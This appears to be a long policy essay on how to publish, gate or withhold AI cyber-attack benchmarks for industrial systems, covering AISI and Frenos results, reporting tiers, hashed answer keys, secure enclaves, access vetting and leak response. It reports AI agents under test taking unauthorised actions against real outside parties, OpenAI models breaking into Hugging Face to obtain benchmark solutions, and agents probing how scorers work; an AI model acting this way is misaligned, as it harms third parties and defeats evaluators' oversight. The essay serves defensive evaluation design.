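The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to last much longer. Keeping the range private could not prevent the models from solving it this soon, since both did so the first time AISI tested them.

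The result for GPT-6 Astra covers only "completed" runs. Leaving out runs that stopped because of a technical fault is reasonable, but leaving out runs that stopped because the model had reached a dead end would overstate its success rate. Twelve successes out of twelve are easier to interpret, though this result is still compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%.

AISI spends much of the technical report on limitations. No security staff watched the network or responded to the attack. The testers had turned off one Windows protection because it worked badly in a simulated environment. The software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards, although AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the outer machines.

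One of Meta's risk thresholds is the automated takeover of a company-sized network that follows best practice, such as keeping software "fully patched". Someone deciding whether a model that solved Zero Energy had crossed such a threshold would have to consider the missing updates and the router mistake. AISI judged that its results supported OpenAI's own Critical rating, whose definition is worded differently.

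They also help with an apparent contradiction. Irregular concluded from its tests that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI then reported that the same model had broken into a hardened network in every completed run. Both may be right, because there is limited agreement on what counts as good protection, according to the Frontier Model Forum. AISI lists the defences its range had and lacked, but readers would need a similar list for Irregular's Elite challenges to compare the two.

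AISI has also reported its own failures. Its *Incident Report* describes a cyber challenge that it ran 122 times with several models in July 2026. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it and published a technical report a week later. Because private tests can affect outsiders, reports on them should include whether anything escaped.

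### Frenos and the missing names

In October 2026 Frenos published the results of its nearly 17,000 planning tests without naming the ten models. Three models produced a successful attack plan in about 90% of attempts, but Sabin reports that three others, which Frenos considered frontier models, succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9%. The best foreign model with downloadable weights succeeded in 36.2% of attempts, and the best American one in 5.2%.

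Frenos ran enough attempts to estimate success rates fairly precisely. If it divided its 2,520 attempts at a complete plan evenly, each model made 252, and the margin of error on a 90% success rate would be about four percentage points. But a reader cannot tell whether the frontier models that did much worse than others were less capable or refused to help. A utility cannot find out whether the model in its security software is one of the three that did best, and nobody can later measure whether a new version of that model has improved.

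*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic claims about AI capabilities, proposes a checklist called VERSIO-AI of what a paper should disclose so that readers can reconstruct which model the researchers tested and how they set it up. A product name alone is not enough, because it can cover several versions with different settings.

Frenos may have wanted to avoid showing criminals which model works best for attacks. This would be a good reason if one of the ten models was unreleased or had unusually weak safeguards. For widely available models, withholding the names protects the public very little, since an attacker can try several in an afternoon. AISI gave anonymous results for four leading models in 2024, as Bowen and colleagues note, but in 2026 it named the models it tested on its ranges. Zhou and colleagues named all five models in PLCBench while withholding the working attacks.

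Stated practice varies more in its reasons than in its results:

| Organisation | What it publishes | What it withholds | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Scores and short descriptions of tests | Some tasks; names of products with unfixed flaws | Contamination; time for repairs |
| Anthropic | "Key information" about evaluations | "Sensitive details" | Sensitivity |
| Google DeepMind | Risk thresholds and some test results | Not stated | Not stated |
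| AISI | Layouts, run counts, costs and limitations | Not stated | Not stated |
| CAISI | Results on a public test, jointly with AISI | Not stated | Not stated |
| METR | Reports that draw on companies' non-public information | Not stated | Not stated |
| Irregular | Methods and total scores | Scenarios; details of unfixed flaws | Contamination; flaws still in use |
| Frenos | Success rates | Model names | Not stated |

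### Two biology tests

Tests of dangerous biological knowledge show two other ways to separate what is published from what is withheld. In 2024, Nathaniel Li and colleagues released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover knowledge close to what someone would need for a weapon, and the team removed sensitive material before posting the rest publicly.

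The Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting and colleagues described in 2025, has 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists scored about 22% on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44% on the full set. The team published its method and these results but restricts access to the questions.

WMDP is much easier for outsiders to use. Any developer can run it without asking permission, and Bowen and colleagues give it as an example of a test that can indicate harmful capabilities. However, it measures only a substitute for those capabilities. A model that knows the harmless facts around a weapon may not know how to make one, and filtering widens this gap. The Virology Capabilities Test comes closer to measuring the practical skill that matters, so its questions are more sensitive.

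An industrial team could write a public quiz like WMDP, with questions about the general behaviour of pumps, breakers and network protocols. Anyone could run it, but it would miss the kind of failure that stopped many agents in PLCBench, where they could change a setting but not control the process. The team could use the quiz to measure what models know and a private test on equipment to measure whether they can use that knowledge.

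### Reporting tiers for biology and the gap in cyber

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information from AI biology safety tests by who should see it. The Forum wrote it in March 2025, based on discussions among experts.

| Tier | Audience | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, outline of the method, models tested, harmless sample tasks, main findings, limitations |
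| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, researchers and other developers | Complete threat models, detailed methods, detailed analysis, ways of improving the model's performance |
| 3 | Those responsible for safeguards, such as the model's developer | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data, private test questions |

A test result can change which tier information belongs in. For example, developers would normally name the models they tested, but not if this would reveal a weakness that could greatly increase the risk of a biological attack. The Forum still favours naming a model that is already public, because outside experts may then help fix the weakness. By this standard, Frenos should probably have named at least the publicly available models in its test.

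Some of the experts also thought developers should publish more when they say a model lacks a dangerous ability than when they say it has one. Results from a model that lacks the ability contain little that would help an attacker, and outsiders need enough detail to find the mistake if the developer is wrong. For an industrial test, this would mean publishing much fuller records of a model that never managed to read from a controller than of one that overfilled the tank.

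There does not seem to be a cyber equivalent. Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* lists only one publication, the February 2026 report on risk thresholds, and says that experts review all material for hazards before publication. According to its slides on information sharing, the Forum also runs a private channel where developers can exchange information about advanced cyber capabilities. This may help the companies, but it does not help a university or water utility outside the channel.

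The biology tiers would transfer fairly well with two additions. Their trusted parties include "key vendors" but not plant operators or controller manufacturers. Both groups would need at least some of the detailed findings from an industrial test, because they are the ones who can protect the equipment.

The other problem is how much to disclose about the scaffold. Methods of improving a model's performance fall in the second tier, although many of the experts wanted them to be public. In CritBench, the ready-made tools raised success by nearly 20 percentage points, so a report that omitted them would badly mislead readers. The Forum suggests a compromise that would work here too. A public report could state what kind of tools the agent had and how many hours the team spent on them, but leave out the functions that change device settings.

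### What the law lets developers redact

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They may redact information when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. A developer that redacts information must describe what kind it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and must keep the complete version for five years.

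New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed developers to redact their published safety plans to protect public safety, trade secrets, privacy or legally confidential information. State officials could ask for a copy with only the redactions that federal law required. Lawmakers later amended the act to follow California's law closely, so developers should be able to redact for much the same reasons in both states.

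Under the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories give the European Commission's AI Office a full report on each of the most capable models, without redactions unless national security laws require them. They publish a summary when one is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and may remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

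The full report has to include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random choice prevents the developer from picking only the attempts that make the test look good. It can also expose bad tasks. In the capture-the-flag study of how agents obtained their answers, about one success in six was unearned. At that rate, five randomly chosen successes would include at least one unearned one about 60% of the time:

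1 − (5/6)⁵ ≈ 0.60

None of these rules covers whether a benchmark's makers should publish their tasks. The rules apply to companies that develop or provide powerful models, so a university that builds a simulated water plant has no comparable duty, and neither does a company like Frenos that only tests other firms' models. Such teams could still follow California's requirement to explain each redaction, which would take a few sentences.

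### A minimum report for a private test

McCaslin and colleagues developed STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests of dangerous biological and chemical capabilities, with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, AI companies and civil society. They say that it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity. An industrial version could require at least:

- the exact model version and whether its safeguards were on;
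- the attacker and the harm that the test is about, and the score that would change the team's conclusion;
- the number of tasks, who wrote and checked them, and one complete example set in an invented plant;
- the agent's starting access, hints, tools and limits on time or tokens;
- how many attempts the team started, how many it excluded and why;
- how far the attempts got, with a measure of uncertainty;
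- a human result or another point of comparison;
- faults in the test and any effects outside the laboratory;
- what the team withheld, its reason and whether the missing part affects the conclusion.

A team should decide before testing what score would change its conclusion. For example, it might decide that a model is capable of the attack if it overfills a tank in at least two of 20 attempts. A team that waits for the results can always argue that the successes were lucky. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for standard reports on AI tests, also includes a question about a developer's unpublished results. Without that information, readers might see results for only the best of five versions of a model and assume it was the only one tested.

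McCaslin and colleagues also point out that some developers mislead readers by substantially changing a public test and reporting the score without clearly explaining the change. If a team gives an agent extra information about CritBench's simulated substation, the agent's score is no longer comparable with the published ones, even if the tasks keep the same names.

The central part of the report on the simulated water plant could be quite short. The team might write that it gave a named model network access to the controller, general programming tools and one hour per attempt, with safeguards off. It started 22 attempts and excluded two because the simulation crashed. The model read from the controller in 16 of the remaining 20 attempts and overfilled the tank in seven, a success rate of 35% (95% confidence interval roughly 15% to 59%). These invented figures would show a utility where the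 model struggled, but would not help anyone carry out the attack.

Readers would still have to trust that the private tasks were sound and that the scoring program had not counted a broken sensor as a success. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving the sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and publishing its statement in the report. For an industrial test, the reviewers should include someone who understands the physical process. The statement should describe what the reviewers did, because reading the team's description provides much weaker evidence than rerunning several attempts and watching the water level.

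## Giving access without publishing

A team can let outsiders use a benchmark without posting all of it online. The methods below run roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Method | What an outside tester gets | Who can read the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Licence terms | The whole suite | Anyone |
| Canary strings | The whole suite, with marker text in it | Anyone |
| Encrypted or hashed answers | The questions and scrambled answers | Anyone |
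| Approved downloads | The files, after a check | Approved people, and anyone they pass the files to |
| Submitted models | A score | The owner, and sometimes the model's developer |
| Secure hardware | A score | The owner |

### Licence terms and canary strings

A licence states what people may do with a file. A team with a simulated water plant could use one to forbid anyone to use the simulation against real equipment or to train a model on it. This costs little and has some effect on companies and universities, which worry about being sued. It will not stop someone who already plans to break the law. To enforce the licence, even against a company, the team would have to discover the breach and pay for a lawsuit.

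A canary string is a unique piece of text that a team puts in its benchmark files so that AI developers can search their training data for it and remove any file that contains it. If a model later reproduces the string, it has probably trained on the files. Canary strings take almost no effort to add, but *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that they work only if developers look for them and act on what they find. A developer who wants a higher score can ignore them. The string is also lost when someone copies a task into a blog post without it.

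The makers of *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, also use a canary to detect leaks. They published the string with the public files and attached it to every item in the private part. They search a model's output for exact copies and near misses. For two strings of equal length, they calculate:

similarity = 1 − (character changes needed to make them match ÷ length)

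The makers' canary string has 28 characters, so a copy with two wrong characters scores 1 − 2/28, or about 0.93. If a model reproduces the string and its developers never had access to the public files, the makers conclude that the private part has leaked.

That conclusion is unreliable because developers can rarely be sure that no copy of a public file got into their training data. An industrial team should use one string for the public files and another that appears only in the private files. If a model reproduced the private string, the team would have much better evidence of a leak.

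### Checking answers without revealing them

A team could also publish its questions and encrypt the answers. This keeps readable answers out of the data that developers collect from the web. But the scoring program has to decrypt the answers, so the key is often stored nearby, and anyone who finds it can read the answers.

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes a scheme that needs no key. A team would publish only a cryptographic hash of each answer, which does not reveal the answer, as Anthropic did with its unpublished findings. Websites check passwords in much the same way.

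Suppose several engineers know an invented water plant called Millbrook. One of them writes the question "What is the label of the valve that drains Tank 3?" The answer is XV-4071.

1. The engineer combines the answer with the question and runs them through a hashing program, which returns a string such as 9e41c7.
2. The engineer sends the question and the hash to an auditor, who never sees the answer.
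3. The auditor sends the question, without the hash, to the other engineers. They hash their own answers in the same way, or leave the question blank if they are unsure.
4. The auditor drops the question if too few engineers answered it or if their hashes differ.
5. The auditor publishes the question and the agreed hash.
6. A developer puts the question to its model and hashes the reply. If the model answers XV-4071, the hashes match. If it answers XV-4017, the hash is completely different, and the developer learns only that the reply was wrong.

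The fourth step lets the auditor check the quality of the questions without knowing the answers. Because the hash includes the question, the same answer produces a different hash for each question, so an attacker can't prepare one list of hashed answers and use it on the whole test.

### Guessing a hashed answer

An attacker doesn't have to reverse a hash if they can try every possible answer. For a yes-or-no question, they hash "yes" and "no" and see which one matches. Bricman makes guessing slower by choosing a hashing program and settings that take one core of an ordinary processor about a minute per guess. The longest possible search then takes:

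search time = possible answers × time per guess ÷ number of cores

| Type of answer | Possible answers | With one core | With 100 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| A number from 1 to 200 | 200 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 2 minutes |
| XV- and four digits | 10,000 | 7 days | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Eight random letters and digits | 2.8 trillion | 5.4 million years | 54,000 years |

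The Millbrook question is therefore a poor one. Anyone who knows how the plant labels its valves could find the answer in under two hours on rented computers. Some of CritBench's answers, such as the number of devices of a certain type, would be even easier to find.

AI models can shorten the search by suggesting likely answers first. A model that rarely gets a question right may still include the right answer among 100 attempts, which one core can check in at most 100 minutes. Bricman reasonably suggests that such a model already had some of the knowledge, but the attacker still learns which guess is correct.

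The best questions have obscure answers that people can write in only one way. The hashing program would treat "XV-4071", "XV4071" and "valve XV-4071" as three different answers, so the question has to specify the format.

Live attack tasks don't fit this scheme. Many different sequences of commands can bring a PLCBench process into its target state, so there is no single answer to hash. A team could publish the hash of a secret word and make its simulation reveal the word after a successful attack. But the simulation would have to contain the word or a way of generating it, and anyone who downloaded it could look for the word there. They could also use the simulation for practice or training. At most, CritBench could hash the answers to its 60 questions about files and network traffic, but it couldn't do the same for its 21 live tasks.

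The questions also remain readable, and a question about an unusual weakness may draw attention to it. Bricman suggests adding less sensitive questions as false leads. But if these made up 90% of the test, a model could score 90% without knowing anything dangerous. The scheme also relies on developers to report their scores honestly.

Bricman argues that hashed answers are poor training material because a reply is either completely right or wrong. This seems too optimistic, because the training by Zhuo and colleagues worked with the same kind of all-or-nothing check. Slow hashing adds only a modest delay, since 100 cores could check 10,000 replies in less than two hours.

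### Approved downloads and submitted models

With approved downloads, the team sends its files only to people it has checked. This takes staff time, and the team loses control of the files once it sends them. It could put a different canary string and a few different valve labels in each copy to trace a leaked copy to its recipient. But two recipients who compared their copies could find and remove the differences.

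The team could instead keep the files and ask developers to submit their models. This is easy for a model with downloadable weights, because the team can run the model on its own machines and return only a score. But the team then has to pay for the computing, maintain the test and manage a queue, which will move slowly if the test uses real controllers.

Commercial developers are reluctant to hand over their models' weights. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights to protect a benchmark. Evaluators usually send their prompts to the model on the developer's computers, where the developer can read them. In an agent test, the developer also receives the result of each action, so a successful attempt shows the developer most of the attack. The developer can promise not to keep or train on this material,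 but the benchmark's owner has no easy way to check.

*TRUCE* (2024) describes another option, in which a third party that both sides trust runs the model against the private test. A government AI institute could do this. Both sides would then depend on its staff and security, and one break-in could expose both the model and the test.

### Hiding the model and the test from each other

Secure hardware reduces the need to trust whoever runs the machine. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so that the company operating the computer can't read it. A test with the system that Trask and colleagues describe goes roughly like this:

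1. The model's developer and the benchmark's owner agree to a test, and one of them rents a machine with an enclave.
2. The chip produces a signed record of the software the enclave is running. The signature depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. Both sides check that the record matches the software they expect.
4. The developer uploads the model and the owner uploads the test, each over an encrypted connection.
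5. Both sides review and approve the code. They may hide parts of their own code if a checking program confirms that those parts use only permitted functions, which cannot send data out.
6. The enclave runs the test and releases the agreed result. The two sides then shut it down.

In the first live trial, reported in November 2026, the team tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the AI consortium MLCommons. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, handled the prompts, which came from a reserve that no model had processed. Singapore's AI safety institute also tested the model on its own private prompts.

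The enclave adds less than 5% to the computing load, according to a figure the paper cites from the chipmaker Nvidia. Older hardware was far less practical. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a small model in an enclave without a graphics processor, the kind of chip that normally runs AI models. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor, and took about 110 times as long. With newer chips, most of the work is in the legal agreements and code review.

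The two sides still have to trust that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer will not collude against them. In the Gemini trial, AVERI also had to accept some Google code that it could not inspect, because rewriting it with public software would have taken too long. Google owned the model, supplied the cloud computers and ran the service that verified the signed record, so AVERI relied heavily on the company it was hiding the prompts from. A trial on another company's computers, with an independent verifier, would be more convincing.

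A hardware fault could also expose everything inside the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running a test on several makes of enclave so that people can choose which result to trust. But this increases the risk of a leak, since an attacker would need to break only one.

Nobody seems to have tried this method on an industrial attack test. The team would have to fit the whole simulated plant and the agent's tools inside the enclave. A real PLC would have to stay outside, where its owner could see the agent's commands. Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could make cyber tests safer by stopping the machine if a model tampered with the surrounding software, but they did not test this in their trial.

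Cryptographic proofs avoid the need for special chips. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) describes how a developer could publish a hash of a private test, along with a mathematical proof of a model's score on it. Outsiders could check the score without seeing the model or the questions. Schnabl and colleagues say current proofs of this kind are orders of magnitude slower than their own method. The proof also can't show that the questions were good.

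### Deciding who gets in

A team that offers downloads to approved users or runs submitted models has to decide who may take part. OpenAI and Anthropic make similar decisions when they loosen their models' cyber safeguards for security researchers.

Anthropic's free Cyber Verification Program has three levels: Defense, Red Team and Specialized. Individuals can get only the Defense level, which covers work such as incident response and malware analysis. The Red Team level covers authorised penetration testing. OpenAI's Daybreak programme has Blue and Red levels and is limited to systems that users own, operate or have explicit permission to test.

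A benchmark team could set levels of access, as IBBIS does for biological data. It could give utilities detailed results and harmless tasks, and share the complete records only with laboratories that need to reproduce an attack.

Anthropic and OpenAI both review applications themselves. Anthropic asks for details of the applicant and their organisation, a description of their security work and a statement that they have the required security controls. OpenAI may ask about an organisation's cybersecurity skills, the work it plans to do and the account it will use. OpenAI's programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, and later added levels for people who supply more proof. TestingCatalog reported that in April the programme was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of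 teams.

A university with 20 applicants can review each one by hand. At least one reviewer should come from outside the team that made the benchmark, because its members might be tempted to turn away a rival who could find mistakes in their work.

Anthropic logs what approved users do and requires them to let it retain their data. Its approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), which one firm posted online, says that monitoring continues after approval. A benchmark team should record who opened each file, when, and which models they tested.

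According to the same email, the approval covers one organisation account and only the uses described in the application, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw it if the firm goes beyond those uses. A benchmark team could set an expiry date, review each approval once a year and remove people when they change jobs. The team can switch off a user's access immediately if the test runs on the team's own machines, but if the user has downloaded the files, it can only ask them to delete them.

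### Small utilities and researchers in poorer countries

Vetting can favour people who are already well known. In an account of applying to Anthropic's programme, AppSec Santa (2026) says early approvals seemed to favour applicants with published findings, conference talks or a security firm with customers. A water utility in a small town would probably have none of these. This is only one practitioner's impression, and neither company seems to publish its approvals by country or size of organisation.

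A small utility could have difficulty with OpenAI's rules even if it is eligible. If its only engineer also maintains the pumps, it will have little to write about its cybersecurity skills. It could authorise a consultant with OpenAI access to test its systems, but the consultant could not share that access with the utility.

The contract may also discourage small organisations. OpenAI makes customers pay for third-party claims that result from certain breaches of the access terms, without the usual limits on liability. Government bodies are exempt if the law forbids them to accept this condition, which may help some publicly owned utilities. A small private university in Kenya, however, might have to decline the contract.

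Large organisations can also have trouble getting access. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 break-in, the safeguards on commercial models blocked its analysis of the attack. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies these as Anthropic's models. Hugging Face used a downloadable model, GLM-5.2, instead (*Security incident disclosure*, Hugging Face, 2026). OpenAI added Hugging Face to its access programme only after the break-in. A benchmark team should therefore approve in advance the people who might need its material in an emergency.

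To include smaller applicants, the team could let a national incident response team or a water industry association vouch for them. It could judge researchers by their university's written support and their plans for storing the files, without requiring a famous employer or a list of conference talks. Running tests on the team's own machines would also help people who can't afford secure storage or powerful computers. A utility could name the model it uses and receive a plain-language report on how that model performed.

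### The answer key is a target

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test obtained solutions to the ExploitGym benchmark that Hugging Face was storing. The two companies describe the loss differently. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the solutions came from Hugging Face's "production database". According to the summary of Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content reached was five datasets that appeared to be connected with ExploitGym and CyberGym, and the only customer records read were operational data about searches. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes another passage from the report that describes the five datasets as containing challenge solutions.

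Those statements cover customers' material. Hugging Face also lost credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's later technical report, as described in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face is the better source on customer data because it examined its own systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that some private evaluation data ended up in a public dataset.

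ExploitGym's makers did not help run OpenAI's test, and their rules on when to publish new flaws could not protect solutions already stored. A benchmark team therefore has to consider the security of anyone who stores its answers or runs the test. The scoring program also needs protection. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed more interested in how the scorer worked than in stealing the answers.

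The team should keep its working attacks against the simulated water plant on a computer with no connection to the test network. The team needs these attacks to confirm that the tasks are possible, but not while an agent is attempting them. If it uses an online storage service, it should encrypt the files before uploading them and keep the key elsewhere, because marking a dataset "private" does not protect it from someone who has broken into the service. Neutral file names would also make the answers harder to find.

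The scorer should run on a separate machine that receives readings from the simulated plant and returns only a pass or a fail. People should also watch the test. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 US agencies advised AI developers not to rely solely on other AI systems to monitor models under test.

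### After a leak

A team may discover a leak from its access logs, a private canary string in a model's output or an unexpected rise in scores. It can investigate a rise by giving the model unused tasks of the same difficulty. Suppose the model solves 70 of 100 old tasks but only 50 of 100 unused ones. A gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. With 14 of 20 old tasks and 10 of 20 unused ones, the percentages are the same, but the gap would occur by chance about one time in five, so a team with only 20 tasks would need other evidence.

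A model that has never seen the answers can also do worse on the unused tasks if they are harder than the team thought. The team should therefore give both sets to an older model, trained before the old tasks could have leaked, and see whether it shows the same gap.

Once a team confirms a leak, it should stop using every task in the exposed files. If its logs show exactly which tasks someone opened, it can drop only those. Scores from before the leak can stand, with a note giving the date of the leak. If the files included working attacks, the team should assume that criminals may have them and immediately warn the companies that make the controllers and the plants that use them, without waiting for a planned disclosure date.

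The first public notice can be short. Hugging Face published one on 16 July, three days after the attack on its systems ended. The company said it had found unauthorised access to internal datasets and credentials and was still checking whether customer data was affected. The detailed report followed on 27 July. A benchmark team should state in its notice which tasks were affected, when they were exposed and which published scores may be unreliable.

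The team also has to close the route the intruder used and replace any exposed passwords. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines as well, and changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week.

Writing new tasks can be slow, as AISI's five months of work on Zero Energy suggests. A team can save time by keeping some tasks in reserve from the start, as AILuminate does. Changing the valve labels and memory locations in a simulated plant is quicker than writing new tasks, but a model that has learned to overfill the plant's tank may still be able to do it. The team would probably need a process that behaves differently, such as a heated vessel instead of a tank, to measure the same skill again.

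## Criteria for open, gated or withheld release

No conference, standards body or government seems to have published criteria for deciding which parts of an industrial attack benchmark to restrict. The test below is new and draws on vulnerability disclosure, biology and AI evaluation. Nobody has yet tried it on a real release.

### Six questions for each part

A team should take one part of its suite at a time and ask these questions in order, stopping at the first answer that settles the matter:

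1. Does a law or contract forbid release? If so, withhold the part or replace it with something the team is free to share.
2. Could the part work against equipment in use, or help someone train a model that would? If not, publish it.
3. Can anyone fix the weakness, and have most plants installed the fix? If they have, publish the part.
4. What does the part add to material that is already public? If it adds very little, publish it.
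5. Would gating stop the likely attacker? If not, the real choice is between publishing the part and withholding it.
6. Could a weaker release serve the same research? If so, publish the weaker version and restrict the original. If not, compare the benefit of openness with the expected harm.

Asking the questions in this order saves work, because reading a contract takes an afternoon, while estimating what an attacker would gain can take months. The questions cover only safety, so a team may still withhold a harmless answer key to keep models from learning it.

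The second question covers finished attacks, functions that change settings through a standard protocol, and large, varied sets of tasks with reliable scoring. It does not cover code that reads the state of a laboratory simulation.

Fixing a weakness sometimes means changing the plant instead of the controller. In PLCBench's single-tank task, the agent has to hold the water above 85%, but the control program's protection acts only at 90%. For the heated vessel, the target is 130°C and the protection acts at 135°C. An engineer could tighten such limits or install a separate safety system that is unreachable from the network. But someone has to make these changes at every plant, so many industrial weaknesses will have a fix that few plants have applied.

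Lee and Brumley had an easier decision with ExploitBench, because the flaws it tests already had official fixes. They put the code, the test environments and the transcripts from all publicly available models online. Those transcripts held few working attacks, but publishing transcripts from a stronger model such as GPT-6 Astra under the same rule would expose far more. A team should therefore decide whether to release a transcript based on its contents, whichever model produced it.

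The team could judge what a part of the benchmark adds to public material by giving a widely available model the manufacturers' manuals and asking it to rebuild that part. Publication adds little if the model succeeds in an afternoon for a few dollars, and more if an expert has to intervene repeatedly, as in Forescout's experiment with an old exploit.

Whether a gate stops the likely attacker depends on how quickly that attacker could find a substitute. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this for the release of AI models, and the reasoning carries over to benchmarks. Sophisticated attackers can steal, buy or build something equivalent, while opportunists mostly use what is freely available. If a group finds substitutes at a steady rate of λ a year, the share of the group still without one after t years is:

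share without a substitute = e^(−λt)

Commey's baseline sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. At those rates, 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would still be waiting after one year, and 15% and 25% after two. Nobody has measured these rates, but they show how a gate can delay defenders longer than the attackers it targets. For opportunists, λ is close to zero, so a gate keeps nearly all of them out for as long as it holds. Gating is most useful when the likely attacker is an opportunist and the approved users include the defenders who need the material.

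A partial release can take several forms. CritBench, for instance, could have published the functions that read from substation devices and withheld those that change settings. Outsiders could then have repeated all 60 tasks about files and recorded traffic, but not most of the 21 live tasks.

### Legal and contractual bars

US export rules can make it easier to publish a file than to share it privately. They cover software and technical information as well as goods. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, a section of the government's online code of regulations, unclassified software counts as "published" once the public can obtain it and freely pass it on. With some exceptions, published software falls outside the rules. A gated release does not qualify, because its recipients have to keep the material to themselves. A US university may therefore need a licence to email the files for its simulated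 plant to a single approved laboratory abroad, even if it could post them online without one.

Export controls may apply to a benchmark's release, depending on what its files do. In 2021 BIS, the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, added controls on cyber tools under an international agreement, so other countries have similar rules. Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*, a law firm's summary, explains that the controls cover products that generate, control or deliver intrusion software, along with related technical information, but not the intrusion software itself. A benchmark's questions and scores are unlikely to fall under these controls, but a scaffold that builds and delivers attacks might.

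The 2021 rule also created an exception that lets companies and researchers export many of these tools without a licence. According to eCFR, the exception mostly excludes non-government recipients in two groups of countries, which include China, but makes allowances for vulnerability disclosure and incident response. BIS separately exempted technical information exchanged for those two purposes. A team can therefore usually send a manufacturer what it needs to fix a flaw. That permission may not cover sending the whole benchmark to a foreign research group, so the team should ask its university's export office before approving anyone abroad.

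A team may not be free to publish a utility's drawings. Governments protect some information about critical infrastructure and forbid people who receive it under that protection to share it. The utility may also have its own confidentiality agreement with the team. In either case, the team should publish a version of the benchmark based on an invented plant.

Industrial controllers come with contracts that can limit what a benchmark team may release. *MobileCybench* uses open-source apps whose licences allow testing, reverse engineering and redistribution of modified copies. Manufacturers of industrial equipment rarely grant such rights over their built-in software. Zhou and colleagues wrote their own control programs for controllers they owned. A team that does the same can publish its programs and tell other laboratories which controller to buy.

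Some agreements to supply equipment let the manufacturer approve or block publication. Before accepting the equipment, a team should refuse such a term, or at least keep the right to warn operators about a danger, because it will have little bargaining power afterwards.

### Comparing benefit with expected harm

If the six questions do not settle the matter, the team has to compare open release with the best gated alternative. Open release makes sense if:

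extra benefit a year > A × N × P × D

- A is the difference in attackers' access: the share of relevant attackers who would have the material if it were public, minus the share who would have it anyway.
- N is the number of attempts those attackers make in a year.
- P is the rise in an attempt's chance of success when the attacker has the material.
- D is the damage from a successful attack.

Suppose everyone who wants the material would get it from an open release, and one attacker in ten would get past a gate. A is then 0.9. If there is one attempt a year, the material raises its chance of success by 0.0001 (one in 10,000), and success would cause $10 billion in damage, the expected harm is:

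0.9 × 1 × 0.0001 × $10 billion = $900,000 a year

With damage of $10 million, the expected harm is only $900 a year. The figures in this table are invented except the $10 billion, which is the lower of the two damage levels GovAI considered for attacks on the US grid.

| Case | A | N | P | D | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large grid attack | 0.9 | 1 | 0.0001 | $10 billion | $900,000 |
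| Large grid attack, more useful material | 0.9 | 1 | 0.001 | $10 billion | $9 million |
| Attack on a small plant | 0.9 | 1 | 0.0001 | $10 million | $900 |
| Frequent attacks on small plants, very useful material | 0.9 | 20 | 0.01 | $10 million | $1.8 million |

Suppose open release saves ten research groups $20,000 each in a year because they no longer have to rebuild the simulation or apply for access. That $200,000 benefit exceeds an expected harm of $900 but not one of $900,000, so the same material could merit open release or restriction depending on which attack it helps with. If it helps with several kinds of attack, the team should add up the expected harms.

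No one knows how much releasing any industrial benchmark raises an attack's chance of success. For the $10 billion attack, a rise of about one in 45,000 would cancel out a benefit of $200,000. No experiment could measure that, since even a rise of one in 10,000 would produce only one extra success in 10,000 attempts. For the $10 million attack, the break-even rise is about 2.2 percentage points. If the initial success rate were 20%, researchers would need about 5,300 attempts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that rise. They could run that many with AI agents on a simulated plant, but not with human volunteers.

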